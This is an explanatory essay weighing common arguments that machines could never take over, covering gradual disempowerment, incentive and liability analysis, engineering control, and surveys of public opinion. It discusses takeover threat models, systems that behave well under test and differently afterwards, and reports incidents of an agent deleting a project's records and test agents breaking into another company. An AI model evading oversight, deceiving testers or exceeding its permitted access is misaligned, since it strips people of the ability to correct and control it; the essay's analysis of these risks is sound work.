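# Why people doubt that machines could ever take over the world, and how well their reasons hold up

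## What the doubters claim, and what a takeover would mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical scenario in which machines gain decisive power over human affairs, against people's wishes and in a way people cannot reverse. Writers have explored the idea since the nineteenth century, for a long time mostly in satire and fiction. It has since become a political issue. By October 2026, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), even leaders of the companies building the most advanced systems were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

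Many people think a takeover cannot happen, and four reasons are common. The incentive argument is that people will not build machines that replace or overpower them, because it is against their interest. The authorship argument is that machines stay under human control because humans design them. The motive argument is that a machine without emotions or evolved drives would never want power. The competence argument is that machines lack some ability a takeover would need, such as humour or understanding.

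### Takeover and loss of control

Each part of the definition of takeover excludes some cases. Software that decides who gets a bank loan has power over people, but only in one matter, so its power is not decisive. A dictator who rules through AI surveillance may hold decisive power, but the dictator is human. If a parliament lets software run the electricity grid but can take back control next year, the transfer is reversible. The phrase "against human wishes" is the hardest part to apply, since people might welcome a transfer of power at first and object only once it is too late to undo.

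Every takeover involves a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that matter to them, but control can also be lost without a takeover. For example, a program that copied itself between servers faster than anyone could delete it would be out of control, but it might not command anything important. Loss of control is also not bad by definition. In a poll of 512 Czech adults by the agency STEM/MARK, 31% expected AI to escape human control and act against people, 12% expected people to lose control and benefit anyway, and 21% expected control to last, as the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz reported in *Skoro třetina lidí očekává, že se AI obrátí proti lidstvu*.

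Either condition could arrive suddenly or gradually. In the sudden form, one or more systems gain control of computers, money or weapons within days or months, before people can organise a response. In the slow form, called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as machines replace them in work and decisions, with no single seizure of power. A firm might let software do its hiring, a ministry might let it draft rules, and an army might let it choose targets. Every step may be legal and profitable, but after enough of them, nobody can withdraw the machines without stopping food deliveries, payments or defence. A reason for doubting the sudden form may have little force against the slow one, because in the slow form people hand over most of the control themselves.

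Extinction is a separate matter again. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, distinguish four outcomes:

- extinction, in which no human life remains;
- near-extinction, in which the human population shrinks drastically over thousands of years;
- loss of autonomy, in which AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or direct their own future;
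- loss of control, in which AI systems hold political control but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

Their "loss of control" is narrower than the ordinary use of the phrase and comes close to the milder kind of takeover. They don't count it as an existential risk, a term they use only for the other three. So a reader could reject their whole case for existential risk and still expect machines to rule. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for example if a terrorist group used AI to kill everyone.

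### Never, not soon, and not a priority

People who say they do not believe in an AI takeover may mean that it will never happen, that it will not happen soon, or that other problems should get money and attention first. Someone can hold the last view while thinking a takeover quite likely, for instance because they think nothing useful can be done yet. Someone else can think a takeover is fifty years off and still want work on it to begin now, if they expect the safeguards to take that long to develop.

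Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another. Two common reasons for expecting progress to stall are that larger language models will not learn to plan and that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that both may be more relevant to the next few decades than to the next few thousand years, the period they consider. A sceptic who is right about the next few decades has shown only that a takeover will not happen soon.

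The best evidence on how often ordinary doubters mean "never" is a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, had issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 US adults on the online panel Prolific whether they agreed, and why, and 31.2% disagreed. Two researchers sorted the 342 disagreeing answers into themes, and a single answer could fall under several.

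| Theme | Share of disagreeing answers |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common objection was about priorities, and climate change came up especially often. The statement's wording probably encouraged this, since it invited people to compare AI with nuclear war, and many did. Most of the 23.4% who denied that AI would cause extinction gave no reason, and some added that AI was dangerous in other ways. The reasons that could support "never" were mainly about control, raised by roughly 30 people, and capability, raised by roughly 17. One respondent made the authorship argument, writing that "humans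 will always have the ability to program AI". Another made the motive argument, that AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because "they don't experience actual emotion".

No reported theme matches the incentive argument. The closest is a handful of answers, filed under control, in which respondents said that people can and will regulate AI. These results don't show that the argument is rare, because Rethink Priorities reported only the most common themes. It had also asked about extinction and global priorities, so a respondent who believed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a dangerous machine had no particular prompt to mention it.

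Rethink Priorities noticed a gap in the "not yet" answers. Many respondents reasoned that because AI could not cause extinction in 2023, nobody needed to worry about it then. That conclusion also requires assuming that AI would not become capable of causing extinction soon, and that people could react fast enough once it did. Respondents may well have believed both, but few said so. The survey shows how some Americans explained their doubts in 2023, but the researchers did not weight the sample to match the US population, and people's stated reasons are not always their real ones.

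By the autumn of 2026, polls were finding outright doubters in a minority, though none asked whether a takeover is possible. The closest question in the United States was in an Ipsos poll for Reuters, where 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, about the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Russian Field put a similar question to 1,800 Russian adults between 3 and 6 November 2026. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 59% called fears of AI escaping human control justified and 31% called them exaggerated, which is a weaker claim than saying it could never happen.

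In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. Concern is a poor guide to how likely people think a disaster is, since a sensible person can worry about a one-in-a-hundred chance. In a mid-September poll for Politico, 17% of US adults thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw no threat, according to a third-hand source, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. If the 7% figure is right, it is the closest these polls come to counting Americans who would say "never", but it concerns destruction, which is a narrower outcome than takeover.

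People are also far more likely to see a high risk of gradual dependence on AI than of extinction. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 62% see a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, while 33% see a high risk of human extinction from its growth. Such dependence falls short of a loss of control but could lead to one.

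### How people make a present-day system

Most of the doubters' arguments depend on assumptions about how a machine comes to behave as it does. Much software still fits the familiar picture of a computer following instructions that a programmer wrote, but the systems that people now worry about do not.

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a model, which is in effect an enormous formula containing billions of adjustable numbers. The numbers start out random, so the output is gibberish. Training adjusts them automatically until the outputs score well. Software feeds the model a stretch of text but hides what comes next, and the model produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software compares these probabilities with what actually came next and shifts every number slightly in the direction that makes the right answer more probable. It repeats this across trillions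 of words.

In a further round of training, developers give the model questions and tasks, and human raters, other models or automatic checks score the results. For computer code, the check may simply be whether the code passes its tests. The software again adjusts the numbers to raise the scores. Developers choose the text, the tasks, the scoring and when to stop. But they do not set each number themselves, and they generally cannot tell from the numbers what the model will do in a new situation, so what the model learns can differ from what they intended.

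A trained model by itself only produces output such as text. Developers turn it into an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps, by putting it in a loop. An ordinary program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model produces a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next command. The loop continues until the task is finished or it reaches a limit, and it can run for hundreds of steps without a person approving each one.

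### The arguments in premises

With that in place, it is possible to write out the four arguments and see where each one carries its weight. The incentive argument runs:

1. People do not build machines that would replace or overpower them, because it is against their interest.
2. Machines can take over only if people build machines able to do so.
3. Therefore machines will not take over.

Few people would dispute the second premise, because even if machines came to design other machines, somebody must have built the first ones. The dispute is about how people behave and whether "their interest" means the builder's interest or everyone's.

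The authorship argument shifts attention from the decision to build to the thing built:

1. A machine does only what its designers put into it.
2. Designers will not put in anything that leads to a takeover.
3. Therefore machines will not take over.

The argument depends a good deal on what "put into" means. The meaning is fairly clear for a program that someone wrote line by line. For a model whose numbers were set by training, a defender of the argument has to say whether "put into" covers everything that training produced or only what the designers meant it to produce.

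The motive argument would hold even if designers were careless:

1. Only a being with emotions or evolved drives would seek power.
2. Machines have neither.
3. Therefore machines will not seek power, and so will not take over.

The conclusion also assumes that machines which don't seek power won't have it. This is a natural assumption about a sudden seizure, but a much weaker one about gradual disempowerment, in which machines could end up with power that nobody sought for them.

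The competence argument allows that a machine might try, and denies that it could succeed:

1. A takeover would require a certain ability, such as humour, understanding or a feeling for people.
2. No machine will have that ability.
3. Therefore machines will not take over.

In each case the conclusion follows if the premises are true, at least for the sudden form, so the dispute is over whether they are true and how much they have to cover. To justify the word "never", the incentive argument needs its first premise to be true of every company, army, government and private tinkerer able to build such a machine, in every country and at every future date, including those who misjudge their own interests. The premise that most people would not do it supports only a weaker conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred groups could each build a dangerous machine, that each has a 99% chance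 of refraining, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them refrain is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Real groups watch one another, which could raise that chance (through a treaty, say) or lower it (through a race).

The authorship, motive and competence arguments also have to apply to every future machine. An accurate observation about the chatbots of 2026 is not enough to show that machines could never take over. The doubter also needs a reason why no later design, even one made by quite different methods, could differ in the relevant respect.

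Anyone who argues that machines could never take over because they lack something must also show that a takeover requires it. Some critics, for example, hold that "superintelligence", an intelligence far above the human level, is incoherent because intelligence is a bundle of different abilities with no single scale. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the danger may not depend on superintelligence. Millions of AI systems of roughly human ability, in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy, could end up in a conflict with humanity that humanity loses. If that is correct, the critics could be right about intelligence without having ruled out a takeover.

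An argument that doesn't prove a takeover impossible may still show that one is less likely, and several such arguments can add up. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways in which humanity might survive: science stalls before AI becomes extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the machines' goals turn out to be harmless, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous machines. The doubters' arguments fit this list loosely. The competence argument resembles the stall, the incentive argument resembles the ban, and the authorship and motive arguments both lead to harmless goals. Any one of these four layers of protection is enough for humanity to survive, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The probability of that is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If that chance is one in two for every layer, the result is one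 in sixteen, and if it is one in ten, the result is one in ten thousand (both sets of numbers are only illustrations). The equivalent figures for takeover would be higher, since a takeover can leave humanity alive.

The low number depends on the layers failing for different reasons. A race between rival states, for example, could both wreck a ban and push builders to skimp on checking their machines' goals, so the second failure would be much more likely once the first had happened. Cappelen and colleagues think that setting out the problem this way puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, who must say which layer will hold and why. That seems fair to sceptics who say a takeover will never happen, but less fair to those who say only that it is unlikely, because people who predict disaster must also explain why every layer should fail.

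## "People would not build machines that replace them"

The incentive argument depends on the premise that people do not build machines that would replace or overpower them. The usual defence of that premise is a shorter argument:

1. Replacement by machines is bad for people.
2. People can see this.
3. People do not build what they see to be bad for them.
4. Therefore people will not build machines that replace them.

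The argument assumes only that people look after themselves. Engineers who helped build such a machine would lose their jobs and their say in public life along with everyone else, and investors and ministers would have to live with the same consequences. Human cloning is a precedent, since it has been feasible for about a generation and people have so far refrained from it.

### Butler's servant and master

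The argument is at least as old as *Erewhon* (1872), a novel in which the English writer Samuel Butler both stated and answered it. Butler reworked an article called "Darwin among the Machines" that he had published in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. The novel describes a remote country whose people long ago destroyed most of their machines after reading a learned treatise against them, and three chapters present the treatise.

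Its fictional author begins with the doubter's case, which is that machines exist only because they serve human wants, and that people scrap any machine that stops doing so. On this view, a steam engine is just a cheaper kind of horse. Machines will therefore remain servants however clever they become.

The treatise accepts that machines spread by being useful but concludes the opposite, that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". People adopt each machine for a good reason, but each one leaves them a little less able to manage without machines, which would also make the machines harder to switch off. Individuals can't easily opt out, because anyone who neglects machinery falls behind competitors who use it. Which machines get built depends on what is useful to today's buyers, who have no reason to work out where a century of such purchases will lead.

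Butler was writing satire, so it is hard to say how much of this he believed. He denied that he meant to mock Darwin, and he gave another Erewhonian writer the opposite view, that machines are extra limbs of the human body. But the argument doesn't depend on his sincerity. It weakens the claim that people do not build what they see to be bad for them, because people may never face one overall decision about whether to replace themselves, only thousands of small ones, most of them sensible. The Erewhonians escape only by acting together to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

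### People who do want it

Some people have also made replacement, or something close to it, their stated aim. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it says it will try to build AGI itself. When the charter appeared in April 2018, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (The Next Web, 2018) described the goal as making machines smarter than people.

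Outperforming people is not quite the same as replacing them, and OpenAI would deny that it wants to replace anyone. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), leaves out the 2018 definition and says that power should be held "in a decentralized way by people". Even so, a company that built what the charter describes would offer employers a better worker for most jobs, and it would not control whether they used it to replace people.

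The founders of Mechanize, an American start-up, give their goal as "the full automation of the economy" in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They plan to build simulated workplaces in which AI models can practise using a computer, coordinating with colleagues and coping with interruptions. They measure the market by the wages people now earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

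They also reject the premise that replacement is bad for people. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that full automation would bring material abundance and medical cures that could extend billions of lives. When asked how people would live without wages, Besiroglu suggested that most could rely on other income, including government welfare, according to eWeek. Others were appalled by the same prospect. Holly Elmore, the director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor, according to Fortune.

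Mechanize wants to automate work, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. A few thinkers go further and accept that machines will take humanity's place altogether. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) of a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and insisted that this would not be oblivion. In a 1995 interview, preserved by Elon University, he called robots "a continuation of us" and said that they would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents.

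Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable. He argued in four steps that no government or organisation has a unified view that prevails over the whole world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also proposed that people should not resist its rise.

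The last of Sutton's steps looks the least secure, since the cleverest people do not reliably rule the rest. Patel accepted all four steps but objected to Sutton's cheerfulness about the outcome. He said that treating AI systems as humanity's offspring gives little reassurance, because nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis, even though they would also be human. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. A change that everyone consented to would not be a takeover, which by definition goes against human wishes, but a few enthusiasts cannot consent for everyone else.

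Few researchers talk as Sutton does, and most of the Americans in the polls described earlier are worried about AI. But an argument that people would never build machines that replace them has to account for the enthusiasts, some of whom have money, and for people who would rather not automate but do so anyway.

### From "bad for all" to "nobody will do it"

Suppose two competing firms must each decide whether to keep their staff or replace them with machines. The numbers below are hypothetical yearly profits for each firm.

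| | Firm B keeps its staff | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps its staff | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| Firm A automates | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

Firm A's managers do not know whether firm B will automate. If B keeps its staff, A earns 10 by doing the same and 14 by automating. If B automates, A earns 4 by keeping its staff and 7 by automating. A earns more by automating in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both firms automate and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their staff. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The firms reach this result even though their managers are neither stupid nor malicious and can see it coming.

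Two firms that both automate could end up poorer if the workers they dismiss were also their customers. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) describes the extreme case, in which robots fill warehouses with essential goods that people have no money to buy.

An enforceable agreement to keep staff can solve the problem. A promise alone does not, because each firm still gains by breaking it. If a regulator imposes a fine of 5 on any firm that automates, automating earns 9 instead of 14 when the rival keeps its staff, and 2 instead of 7 when the rival automates. Keeping staff then earns more in both cases, as it would with any fine above 4.

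Firms that compete year after year can sometimes hold back from automating without a regulator. Suppose each keeps its staff for as long as the other does, and automates permanently once the other has. A firm that moves first gains 4 units of profit that year and loses 3 in every later year. The losses outweigh the gain if its managers value each year's profit at more than four-sevenths (about 57%) of the previous year's. But the threat of retaliation deters a firm only if its rival would survive the first year and still be able to automate.

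The example shows that people can produce an outcome they all know is bad, so "bad for all" does not imply "nobody will do it". It does not show that real firms are in this position. If automating alone earned only 9, for instance, each firm would keep its staff as long as it trusted the other to do so. Real agreements would also have to cover newcomers and foreign rivals, and inspectors would have to be able to detect violations, which is why Sutton's remark about the lack of a world authority matters. The same competitive pressure can reduce spending on safety, and it helps explain how the head of an AI company can sincerely call for a general slowdown without slowing down alone.

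Barnett and colleagues argue from history that attempts to stop a technology fail when it gives those who adopt it quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years. They say the apparent exceptions offered smaller or slower advantages. Americans could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because coal, oil and gas did much the same job, and cloning people would take decades or centuries to give a country any edge.

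This rule is hard to test, because a defender can always say that people resisted a technology only because its advantages were too small or too slow. Barnett and colleagues also have a business that depends on automation going ahead. Their best example, nuclear weapons, supports a more modest conclusion than theirs. Only nine states have the bomb, so restraint is possible even when the military advantage is enormous. But nine were enough to make nuclear war possible, and a few AI builders could likewise be enough to make a machine takeover possible. AI that could do most work would also offer the quick, large advantage that cloning lacks, so cloning is a weak precedent for the doubter.

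### How people could lose influence step by step

The two firms in the example lose only profit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that similar pressures could cause people to lose their influence over society, even if AI improved only gradually and no machine tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why large institutions serve people as well as they do. One reason is deliberate control, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. Another is that institutions need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight, so they have to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The researchers think this need may matter more than deliberate control, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. If machines can do the work, the need disappears and deliberate control weakens too. A strike,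 for example, achieves little against an employer who has a cheaper replacement ready.

**The economy.** Shops sell coffee because customers have money to buy it, and most customers get that money from work. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures that put pay for labour at around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending at about 70%. If firms replace workers with AI, wages shrink as a share of income, and consumers have less power to decide what the economy produces. Firms also have reason to let AI make decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, since a company that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Expecting automation can speed it up, because people stop training for work they think machines will soon do.

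In the milder version of this outcome, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities. Wages might give little warning, because they could rise for a few years before falling. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, while people work alongside the machines, and then collapse before automation is complete. This pattern follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast.

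**Culture.** Ideas, customs and beliefs have always needed people to carry them. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits the damage it can do. Once AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas themselves, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human communities to carry it. People have reasons to let this happen, since AI can provide stories, advice and companionship cheaply and with endless patience. Kulveit and colleagues give an example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and hostile persona called Sydney. Journalists and users wrote about Sydney, and their articles entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. This is only slight evidence, because human curiosity made Sydney famous. Culture is the least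 well supported of the three cases.

Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that people gained schooling and political rights partly because governments needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They compare a future AI-powered state to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less to lose by ignoring the workers. Rulers also have to consider that police and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might remove that risk. Laws that AI systems drafted and interpreted could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI help.

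Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions can't be relied on to correct failing ones, because influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Repairs can also move a problem from one institution to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but people then depend on the state just when it needs them less.

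### Ownership, votes, law and human work

A doubter can reply that machines own nothing and their owners are people. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well on dividends or state payments. But most people own little, and property is only as secure as the courts and police that protect it. Owners also face the same competition as managers. They can overrule the software that runs their investments, but it may cost them money each time. If owners do keep control, a few rich people would rule, which would be grim for everybody else but would not be a machine takeover. The objection is therefore some reason to doubt a takeover, but little reason to think the average person would keep their influence.

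Votes could protect a much larger group. Moravec expected the vote to be one of the few advantages people would keep, and thought voters' main job would be to make sure robot industries kept supporting them. Pensioners have political influence even though they no longer work. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one since, so rentier states show at most that governments tend to neglect citizens they do not need. But Norway's officials, soldiers and police are still Norwegians, and its pensioners have working children. No government has yet been able to do without people altogether, so there is no direct historical test of whether votes alone would be enough to protect them.

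Moravec also relied on law, and wanted legislators to build all of corporate law into the goals of machine-run companies. Competition rules would break up any company that grew too large, and other clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against outlaws. This plan would work only if designers could reliably put such rules into a machine, which is the point at issue in the authorship argument. Legislators would also have to pass the rules before the companies became powerful enough to block them.

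The most hopeful objection is that people will always have work that complements what machines do. OpenAI has said that the human role becomes more important as AI improves, because people set the direction and supply judgement and taste. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* makes a similar point about the near future. Programs called compilers already produce nearly all of the low-level code that computers run, and software engineers still have jobs. By the same reasoning, AI could write most of the remaining code without most of those jobs disappearing at once.

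Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the surrounding thinking to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. If AI can do that as well, people may have no higher task to move up to. They might still find paid work, but the price of machine labour could limit their wages. If a machine can draft a contract for two dollars, few clients will pay a lawyer much more for the same draft. Customers may still prefer a human nurse, priest or footballer, and many people could earn a living that way. But not all of these jobs would give people the leverage that workers have now, since a strike by footballers, for example, would put little pressure on a government.

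Companies' reports about themselves are a poor guide to how far machines have already replaced people. OpenAI expects AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, but it has products to sell. Counts of AI-written code measure the work that people have handed over, but are weak evidence of who decides what the code is for. Kulveit and colleagues propose more useful measures, such as the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the share of economic output that goes to AI. Labour's share of US output had long been stable in the figures they cited in early 2025, which suggests that large-scale replacement had not begun by then.

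It may also stop partway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled while people were still needed for a good part of the work, they would keep their bargaining power. In the wage model above, a stall at the right moment would even leave workers better paid than before.

A slow process also gives people time to notice and respond. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. They add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. That is a fair description of early 2025, but it doesn't prove that a plan is impossible. Industrial countries did limit child labour and working hours by law, even though individual factory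 owners stood to gain by holding out, but they did so when factories still needed workers.

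## "Builders have every reason to keep machines under control"

A more careful doubter can accept that people will build very powerful machines, and that competition will make them hurry, and still expect the machines to stay under control. Customers will not pay for a product that ignores instructions, and a maker whose product causes a disaster faces ruin. This version of the incentive argument runs:

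1. A machine that its maker cannot control is worthless or ruinous to the maker.
2. Companies and governments do not build or release things that are worthless or ruinous to them.
3. Therefore the machines they build and release will stay under control.

The argument is stronger than the claim that people will not build their own replacements, because it doesn't depend on anyone giving anything up. A greedy company and a worried public both want machines that stay under control. Even the founders of Mechanize, who hope to automate the whole economy, need software that follows an employer's instructions.

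### The case from engineering

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that engineers design a product to meet many requirements at once, including safety, and test and adjust it before anyone relies on it. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips ends up turning people into paperclips too. Pinker calls such a system "artificially stupid" and unlike anything an advanced society would "ever invent and empower", in a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces. Even if a laboratory built such a machine by mistake, somebody would still have to empower it by putting it in charge of something.

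Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in 2023 that if people realise a system is not safe, they don't build it. He compared worries about human-level AI with asking someone in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe. Nobody could have answered before the engine existed, and engineers later made jets extremely reliable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed societies enormously over decades while people stayed in charge. They expect companies to keep AI under control mainly because of market forces, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They also list ways to keep control without a person approving every action,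 such as audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving software access only to what its task needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety results. Cruise expanded faster, had worse results, lost its licence and was heading for closure in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause commercial success here rather than merely accompanying it. But Tesla, which has also been aggressive, is still an unsettled case, and four companies are a small sample. Cruise also fell behind partly because it lost its licence, so some of the pressure to be safe came from regulators.

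Aviation has a longer record. Orville Wright crashed during an early demonstration flight, killing his passenger, and commercial flying became very safe only gradually, over decades, according to The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology. Airlines have obvious reasons to want safe aircraft, but Narayanan and Kapoor count early aviation among the industries that competed by cutting corners on safety, along with steamboats, mines, meatpacking and clothing factories. Passengers and workers could not easily judge the danger, so companies could leave them to bear the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor say these races ended when regulation made the companies pay for poor safety. Aviation is therefore good evidence that people can learn to control a dangerous machine, but weaker evidence that its builders will do so unprompted.

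A maker's self-interest is enough to keep its machines under control without a regulator only if the maker bears the harm they cause, finds faults in time, and can stop to fix them without losing too much ground to rivals.

### Damage larger than the company

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company can earn $5 billion by releasing a model, and that the release carries a 1% chance of causing $2,000 billion of damage. The expected loss to society is 1% of $2,000 billion, or $20 billion. But the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, because its shareholders owe nothing once it is bankrupt. Its expected loss is therefore 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it releases the model and comes out $4 billion ahead on average.

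This can happen even if everyone at the company is careful and right about the odds. The company would hold back only if the chance of disaster were above 5%, because its expected loss would then exceed $5 billion. If it had to count everyone's losses, it would hold back above 0.25%. The gap narrows if customers gain much more from the model than they pay for it, but at a 1% risk those extra gains would have to reach $15 billion before the release made sense for society.

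In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. That would help with most accidents, but it would not change the calculations above, in which the company already pays everything it has. Compulsory insurance would work only if an insurer could pay $2,000 billion. For damage on that scale, the law has to impose requirements beforehand, such as a licence or a safety test.

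A takeover is the extreme case, because there might be no court left to award damages. The builders would suffer too, but each can lose only their own fortune and life. Someone who would accept a small chance of personal ruin for a large reward might accept the same chance of ruin for eight billion others. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a milder form of the problem. They write that it is little comfort that a careless company will eventually go out of business if "it might take down civilization with it". They treat this as a reason to prevent so much power from collecting in one company.

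A maker can also avoid the consequences of harm when nobody can prove what caused it. When a car crashes, investigators can usually establish whether the car failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. The effects of social media's recommendation algorithms are much harder to trace, and researchers still disagree about them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces arguably failed in social media, and that TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations. Gradual disempowerment would probably resemble social media more than a car crash, because no single decision would cause it.

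A company does not always pay for the damage its product does, even when the cause is clear. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was clearing temporary files for a project in Bengaluru that records old inscriptions when it produced a faulty command that deleted about 15% of the project's records, according to The Indian Express' *AI's real danger is not the future*. The society that runs the project is spending 1.5 million rupees on better backups. If accidents like this became common, Anthropic would lose customers and money, so it has good reason to prevent them. Self-interest gives companies a strong reason to prevent failures that are frequent, small and easy to trace, but a much weaker reason to prevent a rare failure that would cost more than the company is worth.

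### Finding the fault in time

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a dangerously literal machine would never get near real power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well on minor ones, so the paperclip maximiser would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a convincing answer to the usual version of the thought experiment.

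Good results in a test don't guarantee good results in use, though. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the checks it was partly copying diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that they should.

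A harder problem is a system that behaves well because it is being tested and would behave differently afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to catch deception. Their confidence depends on two claims, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that outside controls are enough even if a system has the wrong goals. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both. Cappelen and colleagues add that more powerful systems need more reliable safety mechanisms, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make those mechanisms.

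People have mostly made technology safer by learning from accidents. Early cars had no seat belts, X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation, and companies sold drugs without testing them. Engineers and doctors then found the causes and fixed them. The Roots of Progress calls this a reliable path to safety, except that people had to die first. It also works only if someone is still able to apply the lesson afterward. People can do that after a plane crash, but a takeover is by definition something they cannot reverse. The doubters' argument therefore holds only if early accidents are small and resemble later ones closely enough to teach people how to prevent them.

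Events in 2026 gave this view some support. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In a September essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the public learned of such agents while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. If that pattern continues, people will get more warnings before anything irreversible happens.

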